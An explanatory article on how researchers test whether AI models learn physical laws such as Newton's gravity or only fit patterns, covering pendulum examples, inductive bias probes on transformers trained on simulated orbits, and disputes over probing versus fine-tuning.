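# Testing whether AI models understand physical laws or match patterns

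## What it means to understand a physical law, and why accurate prediction is not enough

Tests of physical understanding in artificial intelligence try to establish whether a model gets right answers about the physical world from a physical law or from regularities in its training examples. The models range from small neural networks trained on simulated planets to video generators and large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In these tests, a physical law is a compact rule that relates physical quantities and holds across all the cases in its domain, as the inverse-square law of gravity does. A model is pattern matching if it succeeds by relying on regularities in its training data and fails when the task's surface details, range or rule changes.

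When the questions resemble the training data, a model can reach the same answers by matching patterns as by understanding the physical law, so a high score doesn't show which it did. Researchers therefore look for questions on which the two methods would give different answers. This has proved hard, partly because researchers don't agree on what understanding is. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), a news article about one such experiment, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan says that even defining the word was a challenge for his team.

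### Kepler and Newton

Most writers on the subject start with Kepler and Newton. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to find that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions with great precision but didn't explain why planets move that way. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses, the path of a cannonball and the tides all follow from this law together with Newton's laws of motion.

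Kepler also found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. With time in Earth years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the rule is T² = a³. For Jupiter, at a = 5.2, it correctly gives 11.9 years. For the Moon, which orbits the Earth at a = 0.00257, it gives a little over an hour, when the true figure is 27.3 days. The rule fails for the Moon because its constant of proportionality depends on the Sun's mass, which the formula doesn't show. Newton's version, T² = 4π²a³/(GM), includes the mass M of the central body, and with the Earth's mass it gives about 27 days.

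In the MIT article, Keyon Vafa of Harvard says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on the one task they shared, but only Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network for the same difference and found that it predicted simulated orbits well without learning Newtonian forces.

The story simplifies the history. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, point out that Kepler called his book a "celestial physics" and looked for causes, rather than treating his laws as a mere device for calculation. They also place him in the middle of a longer sequence. It starts with Mayan astronomy and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, which forecast eclipses from cycles without any mathematical law of motion, and continues after Kepler with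 theories that deduce particular laws from general principles.

Shalyt and colleagues grant that a predictive model can be extremely useful even if its internal representation of the physics is wrong. They cite GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which forecasts accurately without explicit equations of fluid motion. Someone who only wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow may not need the model to have learned a law. The lack of a law starts to matter when conditions fall outside the range of the data, or when someone asks a question other than the one the model learned to answer.

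### A pendulum on the Earth and on the Moon

A pendulum is a simpler example of the same thing. For small swings, a weight on a string of length L takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to swing out and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. Suppose someone who has never seen this formula times pendulums close to one metre long and fits a straight line to the results. The best line near that length is T ≈ 1.003 + 1.003L, with L in metres and T in seconds.

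| Pendulum | Period by the law | Period by the line | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, Earth | 2.01 s | 2.01 s | none |
| 1.1 m, Earth | 2.104 s | 2.106 s | 0.1% |
| 2 m, Earth | 2.84 s | 3.01 s | 6% |
| 4 m, Earth | 4.01 s | 5.02 s | 25% |
| 1 m, Moon (g = 1.62 m/s²) | 4.94 s | 2.01 s | 59% |

At 1.1 metres the line is off by about two thousandths of a second, far too little to measure with a hand-held stopwatch, so a test that uses only lengths near one metre will not reveal the error. A 4-metre pendulum will reveal it, but only if the training data stay near one metre. If the data extend to five metres and a curve replaces the line, the prediction at 4 metres becomes accurate, but the curve still doesn't account for gravity. It would still predict 2.01 seconds for a one-metre pendulum on the Moon. To detect a model that merely fits the data well, a tester therefore has to vary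 something that stayed fixed throughout training, which is harder when the training set is wider.

Changing the task also distinguishes the law from the line. An astronaut who times a one-metre pendulum at 4.94 seconds can use the law to calculate the local strength of gravity, g = 4π²L/T². The line can't be used this way because it doesn't include g.

The pendulum law is itself accurate only for small swings. At a swing of 10 degrees to either side, the formula is wrong by less than 0.2%, but at 90 degrees the true period is about 18% longer than the formula gives. Someone who understands the law knows roughly where it stops holding, and a fair test should not penalize an AI model for errors that come from the law's limits.

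### State, world model and the ways a test can mislead

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that, under a given law, determine what happens next. For the ideal pendulum, these are its length, the local gravity, and the weight's current angle and speed. The weight's colour is not part of the state, and its mass isn't either, because it cancels out of the equation. For two planets orbiting one another, Vafa and colleagues list the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.

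A *world model* is a model's internal representation of a system's state and of the rule by which it changes. Vafa and colleagues formalize this with a function φ that maps each input x to a state φ(x). The correct output y depends on the input only through that state, so y = g(φ(x)), where g is a function here, not gravity. Two descriptions of the same state must therefore receive the same answer, however different they look. For example, "a red weight on a string of 1 m" and "a blue weight on a string of 100 cm" are different inputs that map to the same state.

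An *out-of-distribution test* uses cases outside the range or the combinations seen in training. For the straight line, the 4-metre pendulum is such a case. With real models the boundary is hard to draw. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It handled nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones, even though they lie between the even ones. Freeborn also reports that when an input has a hundred or more dimensions, as an image does, almost every new input falls outside the region that the training examples enclose, so by this measure nearly everything a network gets right counts as extrapolation. Calling a test out of distribution therefore means little unless the tester states which quantity differs from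 the training data, and by how much. Simulated worlds are popular in this field because their makers know exactly what the training data contained.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Pendulum problems are common in textbooks and on websites, so a language model that gives 2.01 seconds as the period of a one-metre pendulum may have calculated the number or reproduced it from its training data.

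A *shortcut* is a cue that yields the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. If every long pendulum in a training set happens to carry a heavy weight, a model could learn "heavy means slow" and predict very well. The standard real example is the language model BERT, which reached near-human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on spurious correlations in the data, as Mitchell and Krakauer recount in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). People taking the same test usually do not notice such correlations, so a test that works for humans may fail for machines.

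### The signs that tests look for

Experiments measure understanding only indirectly, by testing for behaviour that a system should show if it has learned the law but not otherwise. Five such behaviours recur across experiments.

| Sign | The pendulum's case | Tests that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer under irrelevant changes | A heavier weight leaves the period alone | Physics questions with a changed surface; surprise at impossible events involving varied objects |
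| Transfer to new ranges and tasks | Finding g from a measured period | Models trained on simulated orbits, then given other work |
| Correct response to interventions | Four times the length, twice the period | Video generated from altered starting conditions; agents that run their own experiments |
| Reasoning under a changed law | A world where force sets speed | Recovery of an equation that differs from the real one |
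| Correct explanation | Why mass drops out | Formulas or accounts that an agent submits after its experiments |

Freeborn writes the first of these, stability under irrelevant changes, as a condition. If a change π leaves the relevant structure of a situation ω intact, a system that has not merely memorised should give nearly the same prediction for ω and π(ω). This should hold for every such change. The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because a program that answers "two seconds" to everything meets it perfectly. The system's predictions must also respond to relevant changes, which interventions can test.

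An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value, while an observation records the value it already has. Statisticians write P(p | do(X = x)) for the probability of an outcome p when someone forces X to the value x, and P(p | X = x) for its probability when X is observed to have that value. The two differ in the imaginary data set where long pendulums carry heavy weights. There, a heavy weight is good evidence of a long period, but hanging a heavy weight on a short string does not change the period. A model that learned to predict long periods from heavy weights therefore gives a wrong answer when an experimenter changes the weight.

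Changing a physical law takes the test further, because the right answer then contradicts what the model learned in training. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three leading language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in three invented physical worlds. In the easiest, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. A pendulum there would not swing, because the weight would creep down towards its lowest point and never pass it. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, "Decay World", changes the rules in four domains of physics at once. The models' ability to predict the direction of a change did not match their ability to compute its size, and in Decay World computation was the bottleneck. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, since a model may fail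 because it keeps using the familiar law or because it adopts the new one but makes an arithmetic error. The paper recommends that tests report the step at which a model failed.

Explanation is the sign of understanding that people trust most in one another, but on its own it is probably the least trustworthy sign in a language model, because the model's training data contains so many textbook explanations. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn and colleagues propose two tests, either of which would show that a machine has scientific understanding. The first is whether it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context. The second is whether it can pass its understanding on to a human expert, which a referee would check by comparing the explanations of teacher and student.

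Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, like the idea but see problems with the procedure. A good teacher may have a bad student, and a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass because the referee could not tell their explanations apart. They propose testing the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and testing the teacher separately.

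### Ability, compression, and whether behaviour can settle it

There is disagreement about what these signs indicate. Barman and colleagues hold that understanding a phenomenon means being able to do certain things with it, so the signs don't point to anything beyond those abilities. Critics of language models often argue that such systems lack the mechanisms of a human mind. Barman and colleagues answer that nobody has shown why different mechanisms could not produce understanding, and that teachers also judge their students' understanding by setting exams, not by inspecting their brains.

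Barman and colleagues propose a Scientific Understanding Benchmark with three levels of questions. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron, and why-questions ask for an explanation. Questions at the highest level ask what would happen if things were different. For a weight on a spring, some of these change a quantity already in the model ("What happens to the period if we change the spring constant?"), while others introduce something from outside it ("What happens if the spring breaks?"). Communities of experts would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that some issues remain open, including where to set the threshold for sufficient understanding and how to mark vague answers.

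Freeborn's account looks inside. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the notion of a real pattern, one that permits a description of the data shorter than a full list and still supports prediction. In symbols, a hypothesis H about data D earns its keep if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L counts the bits needed to write something down. Take a thousand pendulum periods recorded to the millisecond. A bare list needs about 13 bits for each, or 13,000 in all. The formula needs perhaps a few hundred bits once, plus a bit or two per measurement for the errors of the clock. On this view Brahe, with his tables, already had a little understanding of the orbits; Kepler had more and Newton more again. Carl Friedrich Gauss went deeper still, since a field that spreads evenly from a point into three-dimensional space thins out as the inverse square of the distance, which is the very thing Newton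 had to assume.

Freeborn acknowledges that compression alone is not enough. "Heavy means slow" is also shorter than the list, but it is a shortcut that compresses the wrong thing. Testers can find this out by varying the situation and checking whether the predictions hold. He and Barman's group would therefore run many of the same tests but disagree about what passing means. Freeborn would treat a pass as evidence that the system contains a suitable model, which has stable links to the world and which the system uses to derive its predictions.

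According to an older view, no amount of testing could be decisive. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in the internal processing that makes one of them intelligent. His example, which other philosophers later named Blockhead, is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an astronomically large table. John Searle's Chinese Room makes a related point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises it, a program could make a computer appear to understand a language by shuffling symbols according to rules, with no grasp of what any symbol means. Not everyone accepts that the inner process is what matters in such cases. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not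 the nature of its processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

Block's argument is hard to refute as a claim about what is possible, but it is weaker when applied to machines of finite size. A table of pendulum periods with a thousand values each for length, gravity and width of swing has a billion entries. Adding a thousand strengths of air resistance brings it to a trillion, while the law grows by only a term or two. A table can pass any fixed test whose questions its builder has seen, but it cannot grow fast enough to cover the new conditions an examiner could keep adding. Success on a small published test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a law, while success across many new conditions is strong evidence, though never proof.

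One could also look for understanding in a model's internal computations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on research that traces these computations, and they distinguish between grasping concepts, facts and principles. A network grasps a principle, the closest of the three to understanding a law, when it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them. Vafa and colleagues caution that the internals of large models are difficult to interpret and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. Freeborn adds that extracting a quantity from a network with a tool built after the network was trained shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

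### A matter of degree

Beckmann and Queloz find that memorised fragments, crude rules of thumb and general mechanisms work side by side in a single language model, so it is more useful to ask which of them handles a given task than whether the model as a whole understands. The mixture can also shift during training. In grokking, a network that has long only memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get unseen cases right, and its internal complexity usually falls as it does so.

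Freeborn calls the typical result in neural networks "fractured understanding", meaning that a network captures real regularities in separate patches that don't combine into a few reusable principles. This account covers neural networks in general and sets language models aside as a harder case. If understanding is fractured, a test result describes only the patch that was tested. A model may correctly predict the swing of a pendulum of any length on Earth but be unable to predict it on the Moon.

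People resemble AI models in this respect. Someone practised at catching balls has some inner model of how balls fly, which is good enough for throws a little faster or higher than usual. Most people would accept that this is a kind of understanding, yet Freeborn expects that the same person would probably miss on the Moon.

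## Small models trained on simulated orbits

A small network trained from scratch on a simulated world learns only from the simulator's numbers, so it can't be repeating a textbook account of gravity. The tester knows the true law and the true state behind every number, and can compute the right answer to any question about the system, including questions that weren't in the training data. After a puzzling result, the tester can change one thing in the simulation, retrain the network and test it again. None of this is possible with a commercial chatbot. However, a small network trained on one kind of number may behave quite differently from a large model trained on the internet.

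### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues chose planetary orbits, which Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravitation predict equally well. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the orbits were up to 42 astronomical units (AU) in size (1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun). The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved on a perfect ellipse.

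Vafa and colleagues recorded 1,000 positions for each system, spaced either a week or six months apart. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each position from the ones before it. Language models work on tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, so they divided each axis from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Two coordinates for each of 1,000 positions in 10 million systems come to 20 billion tokens. The network had 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It never received a mass or a velocity.

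The network's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen, where R² is the share of the variation in the positions that the predictions account for. Planets often move very little between two observations, so a better test is to compare the network's error with the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

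### The inductive bias probe

Those figures don't reveal which rule the network uses. To find out, Vafa and colleagues looked at what it does when it has to learn something new from very few examples. A few examples always allow many rules, so the rule a network settles on reflects its *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a learning system tends to adopt when its data allow several. A network that has organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities should lean towards rules that depend on those quantities. For orbits, the test works like this:

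1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the true state. Vafa and colleagues used weighted sums of the six numbers in the state, with random weights.
2. Compute it for 100 points, each from a randomly chosen orbit. This is one small dataset.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset, which means continuing its training so that it outputs the new quantity instead of the next position.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities, starting from the original network each time.
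5. Show all 100 copies the same unseen orbits. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the answers lie, averaged over the copies.
6. Do the same with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state instead of a list of positions, and compare.

If two inputs have nearly the same state, the oracle gives them nearly the same answer whichever quantity it is learning. In symbols, the probe measures

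Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m̂_D(xᵢ)), m̂_D(xⱼ))],

where m̂_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, ℓ is a measure of error and h is any allowed conversion of one answer into the other. For orbits h does nothing and ℓ is the squared difference, so Î is just the average squared gap between two answers with a minus sign in front. Plotted against the oracle's gaps, a network with the right bias would lie on the diagonal. The orbit network lay well away from it. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

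The probe is easier to follow in a world with only a few states. MIT's article describes a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it goes, while a listener tries to work out where it sits. The state is the pad. Each small dataset gives every pad a label of 0 or 1 at random, and the network, having seen some sequences of calls with their labels, must label others. Two numbers then summarise its behaviour, the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

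R-IB = E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ), m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ), m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)]

The function φ gives the state of an input, 1(·,·) equals 1 when two labels match and 0 when they don't, and E averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often two routes to the same pad get the same label, and D-IB measures how often routes to different pads get different labels.

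Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and a network labels four sequences after fine-tuning on each of four datasets.

| Input | Calls | Pad | Labels over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | right | 2 (state A) | 0 0 1 1 |
| x₂ | right, right, left | 2 (state A) | 0 0 1 0 |
| x₃ | right, right | 3 (state B) | 0 1 0 1 |
| x₄ | right, stay, right | 3 (state B) | 0 1 0 1 |

The labels match in three of the four datasets within state A and in all four within state B, so R-IB = (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. Across the states, x₁ matches x₃ and x₄ in two of the four datasets, and x₂ matches them in one. The average match rate is 0.375, so D-IB = 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

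A network that guessed every answer at random would get a raw R-IB of about 0.5. A perfect learner would get a raw D-IB of only about 0.5, because two pads receive the same random label half the time. In the toy case, the slip on x₂ raises D-IB from 0.5 to 0.625. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores, and the caption of their results table gives 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. In their appendix they describe 0 as perfect, but they add in the same sentence that large values mean a stronger bias towards the state, which fits only the caption. If the rescaling is linear, the toy R-IB of 0.875 becomes 0.75. The toy D-IB would be above 1, which can happen with four datasets but averages away over the hundred in the real test.

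On a row of five pads, the transformer predicted a legal next move every time, yet scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the board, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its R-IB of 0.70 was no better than the 0.71 of a transformer that had not been trained on any games. This is partly because different boards can allow the same next moves. The network tended to treat such boards alike, which does not make it any worse at predicting the next legal move.

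Vafa and colleagues also claim that networks with better probe scores go on to learn other Othello tasks more easily, such as judging which colour has more pieces on the board. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they report the correlations without a sign. Recomputing them from the published tables, using the paper's ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), gives the same sizes but negative signs (−0.96 for accuracy on one task). Higher ratios therefore went with worse learning, though much of this is due to one untrained network with an extreme ratio. The transformer trained on Othello also reached 95.6% on the colour task, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

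### The force test

Orbits allow a more direct test, because anyone who knows Newton's law can compute the force on a planet from the system's state in one line. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points. Its force predictions at the remaining points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. To find a formula that fit its answers for new systems, they used a search method called *symbolic regression*. They ran the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies, and got a different formula for each.

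| Source | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance r. The oracle was a very simple learner that looked up the two training cases with the closest true state to each new case and used their forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers in all five samples.

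The oracle's success shows that the labels and the search method were good enough, but not that the network had enough information to succeed, because the oracle received the masses and the network had to infer them. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, since it cancels out of the equation. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding two labelled points from every test system to the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. For that network, the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

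Vafa and colleagues read the five formulas as a sign that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That is probably too strong, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same kind of system, and a formula search always returns a formula, even when the numbers are mostly error. A safer conclusion is that the search found no stable law in the network's answers.

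An appendix reports a similar test of three large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet with the sun at the origin, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. The task is easy for anyone who suspects an inverse-square law. In the sample prompt, the force at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the squared distance, 728.3, gives 0.0212, and another known point gives the same product. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the answer should be 0.0212/656.5, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor, and the formula search did not find Newton's law in them. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models have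 since had several successors, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

### Three changes to the recipe

Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether models have so far made the leap from prediction to a world model, not whether they can. There was already some evidence that they can with help. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its builders wrote Newton's laws of motion into its design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) proposed three changes that give models less direct help and contain no physics of gravity.

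The first concerns the bins. To an untrained transformer, bins 3,500 and 3,501 are as unrelated as two random words, although they are neighbours in space, so the network has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from the data. Liu and colleagues checked whether the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned it. They used a *linear probe*, a linear model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, which was enough to show the rough layout of space but not the detail, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate positions can't compute a distance, let alone a force.

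More training data helps with this and more bins hurt. In small experiments on sine waves, the error of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

with D the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the bins therefore takes about 2.2 times the data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins, on the other hand, blur the positions, and even 7,000 are coarse for this purpose. Gravity shows up in an orbit as a bend. Over two weekly steps, the Sun's pull moves the Earth about 0.0145 AU away from a straight line, roughly the width of one bin, and for Neptune the bend is about a thousandth of a bin. A network that reads tokens can't see the force in a few neighbouring positions and has to piece it together from a long stretch of orbit.

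Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. The problem is that a network forecasting many steps ahead builds on its own earlier forecasts, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which teaches the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates beat tokens at every training set size they tried.

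Even then Newton's forces did not appear clearly. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law amounts to

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two past positions are enough, provided the network can work out a. With a context of 2, a linear probe read the force with an R² of about 0.999. With a context of 100 it reached only about 0.9, but the probe could now read the shape of the ellipse (its long and short axes and the direction in which it points) with an R² of about 0.998, against roughly 0.9 for the short context. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian one was better at long-range prediction, which they put down to its averaging over many points.

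### Kepler or Newton?

The probes can't fully justify the two labels, because the shape of the ellipse depends on the planet's position and velocity. If r is the distance from the star and v the speed, half the ellipse's long axis, a, follows from 1/a = 2/r − v²/(GM). With GM = 1, as in the simulations of Liu and colleagues, a planet at distance 1 moving at speed 1.2 perpendicular to the line to the star has 1/a = 2 − 1.44 = 0.56, so a is about 1.79. A network that tracks position and velocity therefore has enough information to compute the ellipse, and one that has fitted an ellipse still represents the planet's position, which determines the force. The probes measured how directly each quantity can be read from the network, and an R² of 0.9 for the other set of quantities means that they can still be read fairly well.

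The force was also easier to infer than in the original experiment, because GM was the same in every simulation and the force depended on position alone. In that experiment, Vafa and colleagues let the star's mass vary tenfold. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so a network with a context of 2 could not have predicted those orbits. It would need a third position to calculate how sharply the path bends, and from that the star's mass.

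To distinguish the two kinds of network, a tester would need cases in which they predict different things. The simplest is a push in mid-orbit. A planet circling at distance 1 with speed 1 takes 6.28 units of time per revolution. If its speed suddenly rises to 1.2, its new path is an ellipse that reaches out to distance 2.57 and takes 15.0 units. A network that computes the force from the last two positions can follow the planet as soon as it has seen two positions on the new path. A network that fits one ellipse to its last 100 positions should go wrong until the positions from the old circle have dropped out of its context. Passing this test would prove only that the network relies on recent positions, because it could still be using a memorised table of local moves instead of computing a force.

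Adding a second star would test whether a network has learned the force law. The planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, so a fitted ellipse would not predict it, but the force would still be the sum of the two stars' pulls. A network trained with one star has no input for a second star's position, so the tester would have to add one, retrain the network briefly and count how many examples it needs.

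Changing the force law would provide a similar test. If gravity fell off as 1/r^2.1 instead of 1/r², a nearly circular orbit would not close, and its long axis would turn by about 19.5 degrees in each revolution. No network should predict this without new data, because its training data contained no evidence of it. But a network with a usable internal representation of the force should have to adjust little more than an exponent, while a network that only fits ellipses would have to learn a new family of curves. The test would measure how fast each adapts compared with an untrained network.

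Liu and colleagues report none of these experiments, though they speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism should work in situations far outside its training data.

### Does the test damage what it measures?

Liu and colleagues accept that the original network lacked Newton's forces and try to explain why. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that fine-tuning changes the network, so testers who fine-tune it before examining it may be seeing damage caused by the fine-tuning.

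They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size. This time they froze the network and trained a linear probe on its tenth-layer activations, instead of fine-tuning the network on forces. They then tested the probe in 50 settings outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs, no network | 0.45 | 65.2% |
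| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The first row is a control, which shows that the probe could not have found the force in the bare positions by itself. The last row uses the method of Vafa and colleagues, which gave a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

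Internò and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning had changed the network internally. The deeper layers had changed most, and speed and distance had become harder to read from them, while mass had not. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data. All eight planets orbit the same Sun, so the star's mass never varies, and the network could lower its error on this narrow set by relying on constants.

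The measurements make a good case that fine-tuning on a few planets is a poor way to find out what a network knew beforehand. But this explains only the part of the original evidence that came from the solar-system test, where the data were narrow. The five strange formulas came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with different stars, and the inductive bias probe used 100 datasets drawn from many systems.

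The evidence that the frozen network contains Newton's law is also weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus an extra term containing sines. Two simpler candidates had no inverse-square term, and in one of them the force grows with distance. On the real planets, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the size of the force was off by about 70% for Uranus. It is also unclear how much it proves that a probe can read the force from the network. Acceleration is approximately (r₃ − 2r₂ + r₁)/Δt² for three successive positions r₁, r₂ and r₃ taken Δt apart, so a network that accurately tracks the recent path and predicts the next point contains an approximation of the force whether or not it uses a law of gravity.

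The two groups are asking somewhat different questions. Internò and colleagues want to know what information the trained network holds, while Vafa and colleagues want to know how the network uses what it has learned on a new task. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning for that reason, and because people use such models that way in practice. Both findings could be right, since a network could hold the force in readable form and still not use it when learning a new task.

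Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more physics than it did in its original training. Internò and colleagues ran their comparison on simulated supernovae, which the networks had failed to learn to predict. A probe on the frozen network estimated the energy with an error of 140%, as expected for a network that hasn't learned the physics. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, because the network learned to estimate the energy during the test.

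### From readable to used

Both replies base their case for Newton on quantities that a linear probe can read from the network, but the network may not use those quantities to produce its answer. Freeborn gives this caution about tools built after training, and *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) had already shown how to go further than probing. Its first example was the rule y = wx with w unknown. A network that has seen one pair (x₁, y₁) and must find y₂ for a new x₂ can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂. It can also get the right answer without computing w, by multiplying y₁ by the ratio x₂/x₁.

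Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four checks for whether a network uses a given quantity. A probe should be able to read the quantity from the network's activations. Networks that encode it better should predict better. It should account for most of the variation in some set of activations, so that this part of the network appears to do nothing else. Finally, if the experimenter overwrites those activations with the ones for a different value, the output should change to match. This intervention is the strongest of the four checks. The team used it to try to make 25 small transformers trained on y = wx behave as if w were 0.5. It worked fully in 4 networks, worked partly in 5, and failed in 16, even though probes could read w in many of them.

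They then turned to a weight on a spring, which moves according to ẍ + ω²x = 0, where ω sets how fast it swings. The networks saw the position x and velocity v at regular times and had to predict the next pair. There are several known ways to compute it. The exact one multiplies (x, v) by a 2 × 2 table of numbers called the matrix exponential:

x_next = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v_next = −ωx sin(ωΔt) + v cos(ωΔt)

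Two approximate methods, the Taylor expansion and the linear multistep method, use powers of the time step and are accurate only when the step is short. For example, if a weight with ω = 1 is released at x = 1 and the step is a quarter of a period, the exact method gives x = 0 and v = −1, while the simplest Taylor formula gives x = 1 and v = −1.57.

| Check | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
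|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of variation in activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after the overwrite | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The results in the first row could have supported any of the three methods. The overwriting distinguished them more clearly, since errors with the matrix exponential were about ten times smaller than with the other two. When Kantamneni and colleagues inserted activations for a different time step or a different ω, the networks' predictions shifted accordingly. They also constructed activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes could read the other two methods' quantities from these about as well as from the real networks, so those quantities were probably by-products of the matrix exponential.

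The evidence was much weaker when the spring had friction, and Kantamneni and colleagues warn against generalising from the frictionless case. The experiments also used only tiny networks and data without noise.

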